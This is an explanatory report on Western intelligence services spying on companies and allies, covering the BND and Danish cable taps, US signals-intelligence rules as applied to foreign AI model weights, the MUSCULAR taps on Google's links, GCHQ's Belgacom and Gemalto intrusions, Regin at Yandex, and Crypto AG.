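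These findings have a large gap because Graulich's list included only the selectors that the BND had caught, not any that got through the filter. The committee could not see even that list, and in 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the government could withhold it, because disclosure without American consent might harm cooperation between the services. The BND had also used its own selectors to spy on allied governments. A German law passed in 2016 forbade the BND to intercept foreign communications to gain competitive advantages.

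### The Danish cables

Denmark's foreign and military intelligence service, the Danish Defence Intelligence Service, had a similar arrangement with the NSA, but for fibre-optic cables. Much of northern Europe's internet traffic passes through Denmark. According to the Danish broadcaster DR, the two services had tapped this traffic together since the 1990s, and the NSA could search the collected data with its own selectors. The NSA was not supposed to use this access against Denmark.

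The Danish broadcaster DR reported in November 2020 that a whistleblower in Denmark's military intelligence service had warned his superiors that the NSA was spying on Danish and other European targets. The NSA had allegedly searched for information on the Danish foreign and finance ministries, the Danish arms maker Terma, Saab of Sweden and the maker of the Eurofighter. Denmark was then choosing a new combat aircraft, and in 2016 it bought the American F-35. In May 2021 DR and other European media reported that the NSA had used Danish cables between 2012 and 2014 to spy on politicians in Germany, France, Sweden and Norway, including Angela Merkel.

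The aircraft purchase suggests a commercial motive for the searches, although the F-35's American manufacturer had little reason to want Terma's designs because Terma made parts for the plane. The reports describe what the NSA searched for but do not show what it obtained or passed on.

The official inquiry did little to clarify this. In 2020 the government suspended the head of the Danish service after the intelligence oversight board criticised the service. A commission of judges found no basis for the criticism in December 2021, but it published only short conclusions and kept the full report secret. The account of Terma rests on DR's sources.

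### The American rule on trade secrets

In January 2014, after Snowden's disclosures, President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 28 (PPD-28), which set rules for signals intelligence. It allowed agencies to collect foreign commercial information or trade secrets only to protect the national security of the United States or its partners and allies, and not "to afford a competitive advantage" to American companies. A footnote added that finding trade or sanctions violations, or signs of a foreign government's influence over a company, did not count as seeking such an advantage.

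President Biden's Executive Order 14086 of October 2022 replaced most of the directive and kept this rule in almost the same words. It also lists twelve legitimate objectives for signals intelligence, including understanding foreign governments and protecting against weapons of mass destruction and cyber threats. Collection must be necessary for an approved intelligence priority and proportionate to it. The president can add objectives and keep an addition secret if publishing it would endanger national security.

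Like the G20 promise of 2015, the rule restricts the purpose of collection, but it does not protect companies as targets. It covers only signals intelligence, so it would not apply to a CIA officer who recruited a company's employee.

### A foreign developer's weights under the rule

The French company Mistral has released the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. If it keeps its best model private, that model's weights are a trade secret by any ordinary definition, and whether the NSA may copy them depends on why it wants them.

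| Purpose of copying the weights | Result under the order |
|---|---|
| Giving them to an American developer so that it can catch up | Barred |
| Testing whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack networks | Probably within the exception |
| Learning what the French armed forces can do with the model | Probably within the exception |
| Running the model for the agency's own analysts | Unclear: no company benefits, but it must protect national security |
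| Judging how far France is behind, to inform export controls | Arguable: controls serve security, but also affect American firms' sales |

The prohibition is clear only in the first case. The order does not define national security, and American governments have defined it broadly. Schmid noted that the White House's annual strategy papers of the 1990s called economic security fundamental to national security. Officials who consider leadership in AI fundamental to national security could argue that almost any knowledge of a foreign frontier model protects the country. That argument would stretch the order's wording, because if a commercial lead counted as national security, the exception would leave the prohibition with almost no effect.

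The proportionality requirement protects the company better. An agency can often learn what a model can do by buying access and testing it, so analysts would have to explain why they needed the weights. This protection is weaker for unreleased models and models that refuse dangerous requests, which are the ones an agency would be most curious about.

It is even harder to police how an agency uses what it has collected. An agency could lawfully copy weights to study a threat, and what it learned about the training method could then influence an official who advises American laboratories. The order does not allow the NSA to collect for that purpose, but a company in Paris would probably never learn of it. The order's complaint procedure is for individuals whose personal data went to the United States, so it would not help a company whose weights the NSA had copied from a French server. Lawyers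 and inspectors general inside the agencies would have to enforce the rule.

### How European services describe the United States

For most of this history, European governments protested particular incidents but officially described the United States as their protector. This began to change in December 2025, when the Danish Defence Intelligence Service, which had shared its cables with the NSA, published its annual assessment. *Intelligence Outlook 2025* (2025) states that the United States uses its economic and technological strength as an instrument of power, including against allies, and that it no longer rules out military force even against them. CNN reported that no Danish service had previously called the United States a potential security concern in an annual report. Jon Rahbek-Clemmensen of the Royal Danish Defence College told ArcticToday that the change was "almost a seismic shift".

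The Danish assessment came amid President Trump's demand for Greenland, which is part of the Kingdom of Denmark. In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal had reported that American agencies had orders to collect more intelligence on Greenland's independence movement and on attitudes there to American mining. The assessment discusses American pressure but does not accuse the United States of espionage, which another Danish service covers in a separate publication. It still names Russia and China as the main threats.

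Other Europeans have been more guarded. The heads of the two Dutch intelligence services told the newspaper de Volkskrant in October 2025 that they had become more careful about what they shared with the Americans. When the military service published its annual report in April 2026, its director, Peter Reesink, said that relations with Washington remained strong. According to Reuters' *Europe should focus on own security as global threats mount*, the service also called US politics "unpredictable", and Reesink called for Europe to stand on its own feet in intelligence. The EU's diplomatic service took a similar view in July. According to Kurier's *EU-Analyse nennt Russland „bedeutendste Sicherheitsbedrohung“* (2026), its analysis called Russia the most significant threat and said that the United States, the EU's most important strategic partner, was changing its priorities.

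The main worry in these later texts is that America will not help its allies. The Danish Defence Intelligence Service's *Assessment of the threat from Russia* (September 2026) warns of a low but growing risk of a limited Russian attack on a NATO country. EuroZprávy.cz's *Rusko bude eskalovat hybridní válku s NATO* reports the service's view that the risk would grow if Moscow came to believe that the United States could not or would not defend its allies. An opinion article in The Contrarian, *Transatlantic Intelligence Sharing Is Under Pressure*, includes the temporary loss of access to Anthropic's models among the reasons allies have lost trust in Washington.

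## The NSA and GCHQ taps between Google's data centres

The NSA also collected from American companies. On 30 October 2013 the Washington Post reported that the agency and GCHQ were copying data from the private links between Google's data centres and from those between Yahoo's, in a programme code-named MUSCULAR. The newspaper relied on documents from Edward Snowden and interviews with officials. MUSCULAR is the clearest documented case of a government secretly collecting data from its own country's technology companies. It also involved a friendly state, as the tap was in Britain and GCHQ ran it.

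### Readable data on private links

Google and Yahoo stored users' data in large data centres on several continents, and kept copies in more than one centre so that a fault at one would not destroy the data. The centres therefore exchanged data constantly. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google 'outraged' by NSA targeting of international data centers*, this traffic ran over international fibre-optic lines, some of which the companies leased or shared. Even a line that carried only Google's data could belong to a telecommunications company and pass through that company's buildings.

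SSL, then the standard encryption for web traffic, protected an email on its way from a user to Google. Google's outermost servers removed this encryption when the message arrived, and the message then moved between data centres in readable form. The NSA's *MUSCULAR*, a slide from February 2013, includes a hand-drawn sketch of the point where the public internet meets Google's internal cloud, with a smiley face where the encryption stopped.

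The digital rights group EFF thought the companies had probably left the links unencrypted because they considered dedicated lines secure. The security news site Dark Reading took the sketch to mean that the NSA could strip off SSL and put it back. EFF gave a simpler and more likely explanation, that the NSA found SSL hard to break and so collected the data after Google's own servers had removed the encryption.

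This approach matches the NSA's public description of its work. In *The National Security Agency* (August 2013), the agency said it identifies the infrastructure its targets' messages cross, looks for vulnerabilities there and adapts its collection to them.

### What the agencies collected

The NSA's *The Cryptologic Provider of Intelligence from Global High-Capacity Telecommunications Systems* (2013), a set of slides from about 2010, describes the site as a "large international access" in the United Kingdom that began operating in July 2009. Its equipment could initially take in 10 gigabits per second. New equipment doubled that in May 2010, enough to inspect just over 200 terabytes a day if the lines were full. The NSA and GCHQ jointly chose what to look for, and the slides record a plan for GCHQ to take over the systems completely.

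According to the Post, GCHQ first directed all the traffic into a buffer that held three to five days' worth. NSA software then decoded the special formats Google and Yahoo used inside their networks. Filters kept the data the agencies wanted and discarded the rest. GCHQ let the NSA supply 100,000 selectors, or search terms.

According to an internal NSA document of 9 January 2013, the taps had produced 181,280,466 new records in the previous 30 days, or about six million a day. Some contained the text, audio or video of a message and others only metadata, such as who had written to whom and when, so the total is not a count of emails or people.

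Six million records a day would be about 60 per selector, which is a lot if every selector was one person's address. Part of the explanation may be "IP subnet promotion", which the slides list among the site's functions. The term apparently means that the filters could pass on traffic from whole blocks of internet addresses.

MUSCULAR's yield was small by the NSA's standards. An NSA chart for the same weeks shows about 14.1 billion records from a different cable tap in Cornwall, nearly 80 times as many. MUSCULAR attracted more attention because the agencies had tapped Google's links.

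### Executive Order 12333

The location of the tap determined which American rules applied. Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978 to control spying inside the United States. For messages on a cable, it generally applies when the NSA intercepts them on American soil or deliberately targets a particular person in the United States. Most other NSA collection abroad comes under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981. The executive branch writes the rules under this order, and the attorney general approves the procedures for handling Americans' data. No court has to approve the collection, though the NSA needs a court order to target a particular American abroad.

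An agency could therefore tap a link in Britain without the judicial approval it would generally need at the American end, even though the users were the same. Google moved data around the world regardless of where its owners lived, and the Los Angeles Times' *NSA reportedly collecting data secretly from Google, Yahoo* (2013) concluded that the tap almost certainly caught Americans' email. The newspaper added that Congress had much less visibility into collection under the order than under FISA.

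Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was enough to authorise the collection. Google and Yahoo are "United States persons" under American surveillance law, which includes companies incorporated there. Marc Rotenberg, who ran the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told the Associated Press that the NSA had arguably acted unlawfully because it had aimed the collection at the companies' clouds without any legal order (Baldor (2013), *NSA broke into Yahoo, Google data centers*). The NSA answered that its targets were foreign users and that the companies merely carried their messages. The dispute depends largely on the meaning of "target", which neither company appears to have asked a court to define.

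Britain's part in the programme also raised the suspicion that each service was doing what the other's law forbade. The NSA had written in August that it never asks a foreign service to do anything the NSA may not legally do itself. That could be true of MUSCULAR, because as the NSA interprets the law, it could have tapped the link in Britain without GCHQ.

### Why the NSA tapped companies that answered its demands

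Google and Yahoo already gave the NSA data through PRISM, a programme in which Section 702 of FISA compels American companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. The tap collected data without the company's knowledge, whereas a company that receives a legal demand knows which accounts the agency is interested in and can object, as Yahoo did without success in the secret surveillance court in 2007 and 2008. Analysts with a copy of the whole stream can also search it for people they have not yet identified, while a legal demand has to specify an account.

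The surveillance-law blogger emptywheel (2013) suggested another reason, which was that the court might have limited Section 702 to terrorism, weapons proliferation and hacking. The NSA would then have needed another source for everything else. Documents published in 2014 weakened this theory by showing that the court had also approved collection about a long list of foreign governments.

An excerpt from an internal weekly report by the NSA (2013) suggests that some of the data collected through the tap was redundant. Yahoo sometimes moved whole mailboxes between data centres, and the NSA copied them in transit. The NSA analysed about 10,000 of these archived emails and found that about 58% were more than six months old. Many analysts complained that the old mail was "diluting" their work. According to the report, a FISA request would retrieve "the exact same data" whenever anyone needed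 it.

The NSA did not need the tap to make up for a weak legal channel, at least for Yahoo's archives. It may have kept collecting them because it already had access and nobody had yet filtered them out. Nothing comparable is public about the Google data, so the tap may have been more useful for collecting that.

### What each side denied

General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, was speaking at a Bloomberg event when the story appeared. According to the magazine Reason, neither he nor the reporter questioning him had read it. When the reporter asked whether the agency had broken into the companies' databases, Alexander replied that this had "never happened" and that "we do not have access to Google servers, Yahoo servers". The Post had written about the cables between the data centres, so his denial did not address its claim.

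The NSA's first written statement came closer to addressing the subject. The agency denied using Executive Order 12333 to get around FISA and denied collecting vast quantities of Americans' data "from this type of collection". The technology blog Techdirt fairly called this a "non-denial denial", because the wording implies that such collection took place.

In a longer statement the next day, the NSA (2013) complained that press articles had "misstated facts", but identified no specific error. It said that it collected the communications of its targets "irrespective of the provider that carries them". Alexander told an audience in Baltimore that day that the collection was "not targeted against a company", and then said, "some data we do collect from some of those companies" (Pellerin (2013), *Alexander*). He might have meant PRISM, which he also discussed. But he had just described data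 flows that the agency pursued with foreign partners, and that description fits a joint tap better than a court order served on a company in California. GCHQ declined to comment.

David Drummond, Google's chief legal officer, said that Google did not give any government access to its systems and that he was outraged at the interception of data from its "private fiber networks". Google also said it had not known of the programme. Yahoo said it had not given the NSA or any other agency access to its data centres. Neither company disputed that a tap could have existed, and neither could rule out that a telecommunications company had helped the NSA and GCHQ.

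Google's engineers supplied the best confirmation. Some slides reproduced samples of intercepted data, and the engineer Mike Hearn recognised that one sample showed a database recording a user's login, part of an anti-hacking system he had worked on for over two years. He wrote that there was "no ambiguity here", according to iTnews' *Google blocks NSA by encrypting data on fibre links*. This data normally stayed inside Google's network, so the agencies must have had access to an internal link or to something connected to it.

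### Encryption between data centres

Google was already working to encrypt the links when the Post published its story in October. Reason's *Google Encrypts Data Streams in Slap at NSA* dates the plan to 2012, and the company sped it up after Snowden's first disclosures in June 2013. Eric Grosse, who headed Google's security engineering, called the contest with government agencies an "arms race" and the agencies "among the most skilled players in this game". Within about a week of the Post's story, Hearn and his colleague Brandon Downey announced that the traffic was now encrypted, in angry posts covered by Techdirt's *Pissed Off Google Security Guys Issue FU To NSA* (2013).

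The other companies moved more slowly:

| Company | Public commitment | Date for encrypting the links |
|---|---|---|
| Google | September 2013, for a plan from 2012 | Engineers announced it in early November 2013 |
| Yahoo | November 2013 | Announced as complete on 31 March 2014 |
| Microsoft | December 2013 | Promised by the end of 2014 |

The Post's main report had not named Microsoft, but the company's general counsel, Brad Smith, compared government snooping to the work of sophisticated hackers. The companies also risked losing customers. Sanger and Perlroth describe threats in Brazil and Germany to entrust data only to local providers in *Google is encrypting more data as it moves between servers*. Google was also laying its own undersea cables, at first to save money and later to control who handled its customers' data.

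Sanger and Perlroth also report that Google, Facebook and Microsoft were adopting "perfect forward secrecy" for consumer traffic. With this method, the two computers agree on a temporary key for each connection and then delete it, so an agency that has recorded the traffic cannot decrypt it later by stealing or demanding the company's long-term key.

Encrypting a link makes copied data unreadable without the key, though an eavesdropper can still see how much data passes and when. It doesn't protect the data at the ends of the link, where the servers have to decrypt it to use it. EFF advised companies to consider also encrypting traffic between machines within a data centre, because an attacker might infect the routers and switches there. EFF found no sign of such attacks in the Post's report.

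The NSA had hackers who could enter those machines. A chart in its slides shows that in the first months of 2010, cables supplied 61% of the agency's contributions to the President's Daily Brief, and "endpoints", presumably computers the agency had entered, supplied 6%. Better encryption on cables gave the agency a reason to put more effort into endpoints, though the chart is too early to show whether it did.

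Link encryption also does not stop a legal demand, since the company holds the keys and can be required to produce the data. PRISM, which relied on such demands, worked just as well after Google encrypted its links. Link encryption would not stop an employee with access to the servers or the keys from copying the data either.

### How the agencies reached the links, and whether they still do

The Post reported that the agencies had access to a cable or switch through which an unnamed telecommunications provider relayed the traffic. It did not establish whether the provider cooperated, acted under a secret British order or knew nothing about the access. Leaked documents show that GCHQ relied on both a cooperating company and hacking for the larger Cornish tap. Cable & Wireless, a British telecommunications company, helped with the interception and received millions of pounds for its costs.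 The owner of the tapped cables did not cooperate, so GCHQ hacked into its network to get information about how the cables were performing.

The public does not know whether the agencies still collect data this way. Encryption should have made the 2013 tap nearly useless for reading Google's traffic, unless the agencies obtained the keys, but they may have found other links that companies had not encrypted. The law still permits the method. The NSA says on its current website that it uses Executive Order 12333 to collect from communications systems around the world, and that giving details would damage national security. President Biden's 2022 order requires agencies to prefer targeted collection and restricts the purposes of bulk collection, but it does not prohibit collection from company links.

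In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's earlier bulk interception system had violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body authorised the warrants. Parliament had already replaced that system with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which requires a judicial commissioner to approve a minister's warrant for bulk interception. The warrants are secret, so a company would not normally learn that GCHQ was tapping its links.

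## GCHQ's break-ins at Belgacom and Gemalto

GCHQ copied data from Google's links without entering Google's computers, but in the same period it did break into other companies. Snowden's documents describe two of these break-ins in detail, at Belgacom and Gemalto. Belgacom, now Proximus, is Belgium's largest telecommunications company, and the Belgian state is its main owner. Gemalto, a French-Dutch company, was the world's largest maker of SIM cards, the chips that identify a phone to its network. Belgium, France and the Netherlands are NATO allies of Britain, and at the time all four countries belonged to the EU.

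### What GCHQ wanted from Belgacom

GCHQ's main target was BICS, a Belgacom subsidiary that carries calls and data between phone companies in Europe, Africa, the Middle East and elsewhere. BICS ran one of the world's largest roaming hubs, which pass data between a traveller's home network and the local network abroad. It therefore handled the traffic of many people who had never been Belgacom customers.

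A GCHQ presentation quoted in Statewatch's *Belgacom Attack* gives the goal of the project, code-named Operation Socialist, as "to enable better exploitation of Belgacom". According to documents reported by The Intercept (2015), GCHQ wanted to spy on the phones of surveillance targets travelling in Europe. It also planned to use its access to Belgacom to enter the company's links with foreign partners and collect messages passing between Europe and other regions. GCHQ did this partly to get around encryption. Since 2009 it had been working with its Five Eyes partners on ways into telecommunications networks, so that it could collect traffic before it was encrypted.

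Belgacom's customers included NATO, the European Commission and the European Parliament. According to VRT NWS's *Britain's GCHQ hacked Belgacom's computers*, the documents show that GCHQ intercepted NATO and EU communications, though Belgacom has always denied that the spying affected customers. The Intercept's *How U.K. Spies Hacked a European Ally and Got Away With It* (2018) describes spying on these bodies only as a possible motive. An agency inside the hub would probably have collected some of their messages whatever it was looking for.

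### Three engineers

GCHQ got into Belgacom's network by targeting the employees who maintained and secured it, because their computers could already reach its most sensitive parts. According to The Intercept, the agency keeps databases on the computers of such engineers and system administrators around the world. It searched its store of intercepted internet traffic for addresses it associated with Belgacom's engineers and found their cookies, the small files by which websites such as Google and LinkedIn recognise a returning visitor. GCHQ used the cookies to confirm who the engineers were.

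GCHQ picked three engineers and steered them to a fake LinkedIn page that installed malware on their computers. The agency could then use whatever access the engineers had.

An internal review of operations from January to March 2011 recorded access "both deep into the network and at the edge of the network". By December GCHQ had also entered links that carried mobile internet traffic between Belgacom and other operators, and a document from late that year called the work "hugely successful". These claims can be checked against the findings of Belgacom's investigators, who found malware on more than 120 of the company's systems, including up to 70 personal computers, and on the Cisco routers at the core of its international network. GCHQ may have entered the routers remotely, or someone may have tampered with them before delivery.

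### Discovery and clean-up

In the summer of 2012 one of Belgacom's email servers began to fail, but staff took it for an ordinary fault. In June 2013 a Windows update made the problem worse. Microsoft could not explain it, so Belgacom called in Fox-IT, a Dutch security firm, which found malware disguised as Microsoft software. People close to the investigation told The Intercept that the malware would probably have stayed for several more years if the server had not malfunctioned. Computable, citing the Belgian newspaper De Tijd, reports that the spies had already been inside for two and a half years.

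Accounts of the clean-up differ. Soon after the discovery on the routers, Belgacom told Fox-IT to stop work and write up its findings, and it let only Cisco employees handle the routers. One investigator complained that this ruled out an independent inspection. On 30 August the intruders remotely deleted parts of the malware, apparently because they knew Belgacom had found it, but the investigators had already made copies. Belgacom, the police and military intelligence began removing the rest on 14 September.

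Belgacom told a European Parliament committee that the clean-up had been "meticulous". A source familiar with the investigation called it partial and believed some of the malware was still there. Belgacom had an interest in declaring its network clean, and it had already told the public there was no sign of any impact on customers, which GCHQ's documents contradict. The source's claim is hard to test because no independent investigator examined the routers.

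Belgacom replaced thousands of computers at a cost of several million euros and, according to The Intercept, committed more than $55 million to improving its security. Among other changes, it cut the number of computers that could reach the sensitive parts of its systems.

Security researchers named the malware Regin after finding it in telecommunications networks, governments and research organisations in countries including Germany, Iran, Brazil, Russia and Syria. CERT-EU's *Russian digital services provider targeted by Western intelligence agencies* (2019), a memo from the EU institutions' computer security team, quotes the American security firm Symantec as saying that almost half of the infections hit private individuals and small businesses.

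Two code names in the Belgacom malware samples, "Legspin" and "Hopscotch", also appear in GCHQ's leaked documents. This is strong evidence of where the malware came from, because an outsider is unlikely to have known the names before the leak. It is weaker evidence of who used the malware, because GCHQ and the NSA shared some tools. For Belgacom, the documents describing the operation itself provide the evidence that GCHQ carried it out.

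### The Belgian investigation

Belgacom complained to a federal prosecutor in July 2013, and the police and intelligence services began a joint investigation. They traced the stolen data to rented servers in India, the Netherlands, Indonesia and Romania. The companies that owned the servers handed over their customers' names and addresses, but the customers did not exist, and one address, in Germany, was a theatre. Some payments came from prepaid cards bought anonymously in England.

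The investigators were sure that GCHQ was responsible, but they needed evidence that would stand up in court. They did not consider the Snowden documents direct evidence, because these were partly redacted copies from the press. Snowden might have been able to verify the documents, but he was in Russia. A senior prosecutor, Frederic Van Leeuw, opposed interviewing him because it could upset the United States, whose help Belgium needed against terrorism. Europol, the EU's police agency, also refused to help. According to two people familiar with the exchange, it said it would not investigate a member state. When The Intercept asked which rule prevented it from doing so, Europol's spokesman cited one that took effect only in 2017.

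In 2018 the federal prosecutors described their findings in a confidential report to Belgium's National Security Council, and the report leaked to the newspaper De Standaard. Hope's *British intelligence hacked Belgacom then sabotaged investigation* says the prosecutors considered British intelligence the main actor. The intruders had installed spy software from three internet addresses in Britain, which the investigators thought belonged to front companies. Computable, summarising the same newspaper, gives a weaker conclusion, that GCHQ was at least involved.

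When the Belgians asked who was behind the three companies, Britain refused to help, saying that cooperation would endanger its "sovereignty, security and public order". Hope calls only this refusal sabotage, although the word would better fit the deletion of the malware in August 2013.

The report named no suspects who could be convicted in court. De Tijd reported that prosecutors would close the case without charges for lack of evidence against particular people. Even if they had identified suspects, a prosecution would have faced political obstacles. Sources told The Intercept that Britain would probably never have extradited a GCHQ employee, and that Belgian politicians were reluctant to risk the dispute that would follow if police arrested one visiting Belgium.

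The British government has never acknowledged the operation. In 2013 it declined to send GCHQ's director to a European Parliament hearing and wrote in a letter that intelligence work was "the sole responsibility of each Member State" (Statewatch, *Belgacom downplays UK hacking allegations at EU hearing*). GCHQ says only that its work is lawful, necessary and proportionate.

In 2016 Alexander De Croo, the Belgian minister responsible for telecommunications, publicly wondered whether his country's own intelligence services had agreed to the operation. According to the prosecutors' report, however, Britain hid it from the Belgian government and its security services, which the report calls "exceptional between EU states". The prosecutors warned of a diplomatic incident, but the two countries have remained close partners. In the Prime Minister of Belgium's later *Joint Statement on Bilateral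 Cooperation between the United Kingdom and Belgium*, the governments say they will look to cooperate on cyber threats.

### SIM-card keys at Gemalto

On 19 February 2015, The Intercept (2015) reported that a joint GCHQ and NSA team had broken into Gemalto's network to steal encryption keys. Every SIM card holds a secret key, and the phone company keeps a copy so that the phone and the network can recognise each other and encrypt what they send over the air. Phone companies usually buy the cards from a supplier such as Gemalto, which burns a key into each chip and sends the phone company a file with the copies.

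A SIM supplier's keys are far more useful to an intelligence agency than one phone company's. Gemalto produced about two billion SIM cards a year for some 450 operators, and the same factory made cards for many of them. An agency with the keys could intercept calls over the air and decrypt them without asking a government or leaving a trace on the operator's network.

Phone networks also did not use the temporary keys that Google and other web companies were adopting. The key on a SIM card stayed the same for as long as the card was in use, so it could decrypt a year of recorded traffic.

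GCHQ had two ways to get the keys. The simpler one was to intercept the files as suppliers and phone companies exchanged them, because some companies emailed them with weak encryption or none. In one two-week trial in early 2010, GCHQ read the email of 130 people at phone companies and card suppliers and collected nearly 8,000 keys. In another, it collected 85,000 from only six email addresses. The Intercept puts the total for three months in the millions, but the figures it lists add up to several hundred thousand.

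GCHQ's more ambitious method was to break into the card suppliers. In 2011 it searched the email of Gemalto employees in France and Poland, hoping to gain access to the company's French headquarters and the centres where it put keys on cards. GCHQ was preparing a similar operation against the German supplier Giesecke & Devrient.

### What Gemalto said it found

Gemalto (2015) published its own findings six days after the disclosure. It said that an operation by the two agencies "probably happened", and connected the operation with two sophisticated attacks it had detected in 2010. In June, someone had tried to spy on the office network at a French site, and in July, someone had sent one of Gemalto's customers emails that carried malware and appeared to come from the company. Gemalto disputed the leaked documents' account of how much the agencies had obtained.

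| Question | GCHQ's documents, as The Intercept reported them | Gemalto's finding |
|---|---|---|
| How far did the intruders get? | Malware on several computers; "believe we have their entire network" | Only office networks, which do not store keys |
| Did they steal keys? | Yes, in bulk, as suppliers and operators exchanged them | No massive theft; a secure transfer system left only rare exceptions |
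| What could they do with the keys? | Decrypt calls and data | Spy on old 2G networks, but not on 3G or 4G |

Gemalto also pointed out errors in the documents. It had never sold SIM cards to four of the twelve operators they listed, including the Somali one from which GCHQ took 300,000 keys. The documents also listed Gemalto card centres in Japan, Colombia and Italy, where it had none at the time. In one GCHQ table, only 38 of 1,719 exchanges of keys came from SIM suppliers. GCHQ therefore probably got most of the stolen keys through other companies' carelessness, but these points do not rule out a breach of Gemalto's internal network.

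The critics in The Intercept's *Gemalto Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2015) objected mainly to the speed of the investigation. Ronald Prins of Fox-IT, the firm that had worked at Belgacom, said nobody could do a true forensic investigation of such a complex environment so quickly. Christopher Soghoian of the American Civil Liberties Union said Gemalto seemed to have merely asked its security team which attacks it had noticed. Gemalto's own description is similar. It says it relied on the leaked documents and its monitoring tools' records. Such records are poor evidence of whether an intruder got in if the intruder avoided detection, as GCHQ did at Belgacom for years.

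Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, disputed the claim about newer networks, saying that "no encryption mechanism stands up to key theft". Gemalto had argued that someone with the keys to a 3G or 4G card still could not connect to the network, but an agency that records signals from the air only needs to decrypt them. Gemalto's better argument was that some operators used their own secret algorithms, which an eavesdropper would also have to obtain.

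Gemalto had a commercial reason to reassure people, because its market value fell by half a billion dollars at one point after the disclosure. GCHQ's claim to have the "entire network" is also doubtful. If the slide dates from 2010, as the article implies, the agency was still trying to get into the core data stores at the French headquarters a year later. GCHQ recorded that its automated method had failed against Pakistani networks, and Gemalto confirmed that it had used secure transfer there, so the two accounts agree that secure transfer worked. The published evidence supports a break-in to Gemalto's office computers and the theft of many keys in transit, but it does not establish that the agencies reached the systems where Gemalto generated or stored keys.

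Gemalto did not sue. Its chief executive, Olivier Piou, said that the conclusions would be difficult to prove legally and that suing a state was costly, slow and "rather arbitrary".

### Employees as the way in

GCHQ wanted the messages of people who used the networks and had little interest in either company's own business. Belgacom carried those messages, and Gemalto held the keys to them. Because the aim was not commercial, neither operation would have broken the G20 promise of 2015, and the American rule on trade secrets would probably not have stopped the NSA from helping at Gemalto.

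GCHQ targeted employees for their access. At Belgacom, it chose network engineers. At Gemalto and other firms, it searched more broadly, scoring more than 150 email addresses by how often their users mentioned certain technical terms. It singled out a Gemalto employee in Thailand because he sent encrypted files, which suggested he might be handling something valuable.

As far as is known, none of these people helped GCHQ knowingly, so background checks would not have flagged them. An intruder who takes over an administrator's computer can also be hard to notice, because administrators have good reasons to enter sensitive systems. At Belgacom, the spies collected the stolen data during business hours, when it blended into normal traffic.

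Green said that people might once have believed GCHQ would not go after system administrators in allied countries, but that now "everyone is a valid target". The documents support him for telecommunications and SIM-card companies, but they show less about companies that neither carry nor protect messages.

### Regin at Yandex

Reuters' *Western Intelligence Hacked 'Russia's Google' Yandex to Spy on Accounts* (2019) cites four people with knowledge of the matter, who said that hackers working for Western intelligence broke into the research and development unit of the Russian search company Yandex in late 2018 and deployed Regin. The immediate target was the company's technical knowledge. The case is evidence of what Five Eyes services look for inside a technology company, but not of how their governments treat allies, because Russia is not a friendly state of any Five Eyes country.

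The hackers targeted a group of developers and appeared to want information on how Yandex checks the identity of its users, which might let an agency impersonate a user and read private messages. The sources said that the purpose was espionage rather than disruption or the theft of intellectual property. Like Gemalto's keys, Yandex's know-how was therefore valuable to the intruders because it could give them access to other people's messages.

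Yandex confirmed the attack and said its security team detected it "at a very early stage" and stopped it before it did any damage. The sources told Reuters that the hackers had access for at least several weeks. These accounts could both be true if the hackers had not yet found what they wanted, but detection after several weeks is hard to describe as very early.

The evidence for Western responsibility comes from the sources and the malware. Kaspersky, the Russian security firm that Yandex called in, concluded privately that the hackers probably had ties to Western intelligence. Researchers had known about Regin since 2014, so another group could have reused it to mislead investigators, but this is less likely because some of the code at Yandex had not appeared in any known attack. Reuters could not determine which of the five countries was responsible, and all of their intelligence agencies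 declined to comment.

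## Suppliers as a way in: Crypto AG, Dual EC and intercepted routers

GCHQ went after Gemalto because it supplied hundreds of phone companies. An intelligence service can get similar reach by weakening a product before the customer receives it, which leaves the customer's security staff with no break-in to notice. It can do this by owning the supplier, writing the technical standard that suppliers follow, changing a supplier's code, or tampering with the product in transit.

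### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries, and from 1970 the CIA and West Germany's BND secretly owned it. Miller (2020) reported in the Washington Post article *The intelligence coup of the century* that the CIA read the encrypted communications of allies and adversaries for decades. The article drew on two internal histories, one by the CIA and one by the BND, and neither agency disputed that they were genuine.

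American influence began before the purchase. In 1951 the company's founder, Boris Hagelin, promised the American codebreaker William Friedman that he would sell his best machines only to countries Washington approved. When electronics replaced gears in the 1960s, Hagelin needed outside help, and the NSA designed the inner workings of a new model, the H-460. In 1970 the CIA and the BND bought him out for about $5.75 million. A Liechtenstein law firm hid their ownership through shell companies and shares that named no owner.

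The machines scrambled a message by combining it with a long stream of characters that had to look random. The NSA designed circuits whose stream looked endless but repeated often enough for its computers to find the pattern. The agencies still had to intercept the messages, but decoding them could take seconds instead of months. Crypto made at least two versions of each product, a secure one for friendly governments and a rigged one for everyone else. According to the BND history, the flaws had to escape the usual statistical tests and look like human error if anyone found them.

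Crypto's own engineers did find some. Peter Frutiger apparently repaired Syria's machines. The chief executive fired him in 1977 after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages. Another engineer, Mengia Caflisch, designed an algorithm so strong that managers stopped production after 50 machines and sold those to banks. In 1979 the agencies recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematician whose reputation discouraged the staff from arguing. He also reassured customers. After the Falklands War he told Argentina that its main Crypto machines were unbreakable, and it kept buying them.

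Several of Crypto AG's customers were friends of the United States. Saudi Arabia was the largest in 1981, and Italy, Jordan and South Korea were also among the leading ones. Being a customer does not prove that a government received rigged machines, but Miller reports that American targets included Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey, all NATO members. In 1978 the NSA also read President Anwar Sadat's messages to Cairo while he negotiated with Israel at Camp David.

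The two owners often argued over which countries should get the secure version. Wolbert Smidt, a former BND director, complained that the Americans wanted to treat their allies the same as Third World countries. His complaint is consistent with the list of NATO targets, though BND officials had an interest in appearing the more scrupulous partner, and their service had taken its share of the profits for over twenty years.

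The partnership ended after Iran arrested Hans Buehler, a Crypto salesman who knew nothing about the rigging, in 1992. Iran released him nine months later for $1 million, which the BND secretly supplied, and he began telling journalists about his suspicions. The German government feared how Europe would react if its role came out, and in September 1993 the CIA agreed to buy the German share for $17 million. Italy and Saudi Arabia were among the countries that later cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran soon resumed buying. Current and former officials told Miller that the CIA kept the company until 2018.

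### The Swiss inquiry

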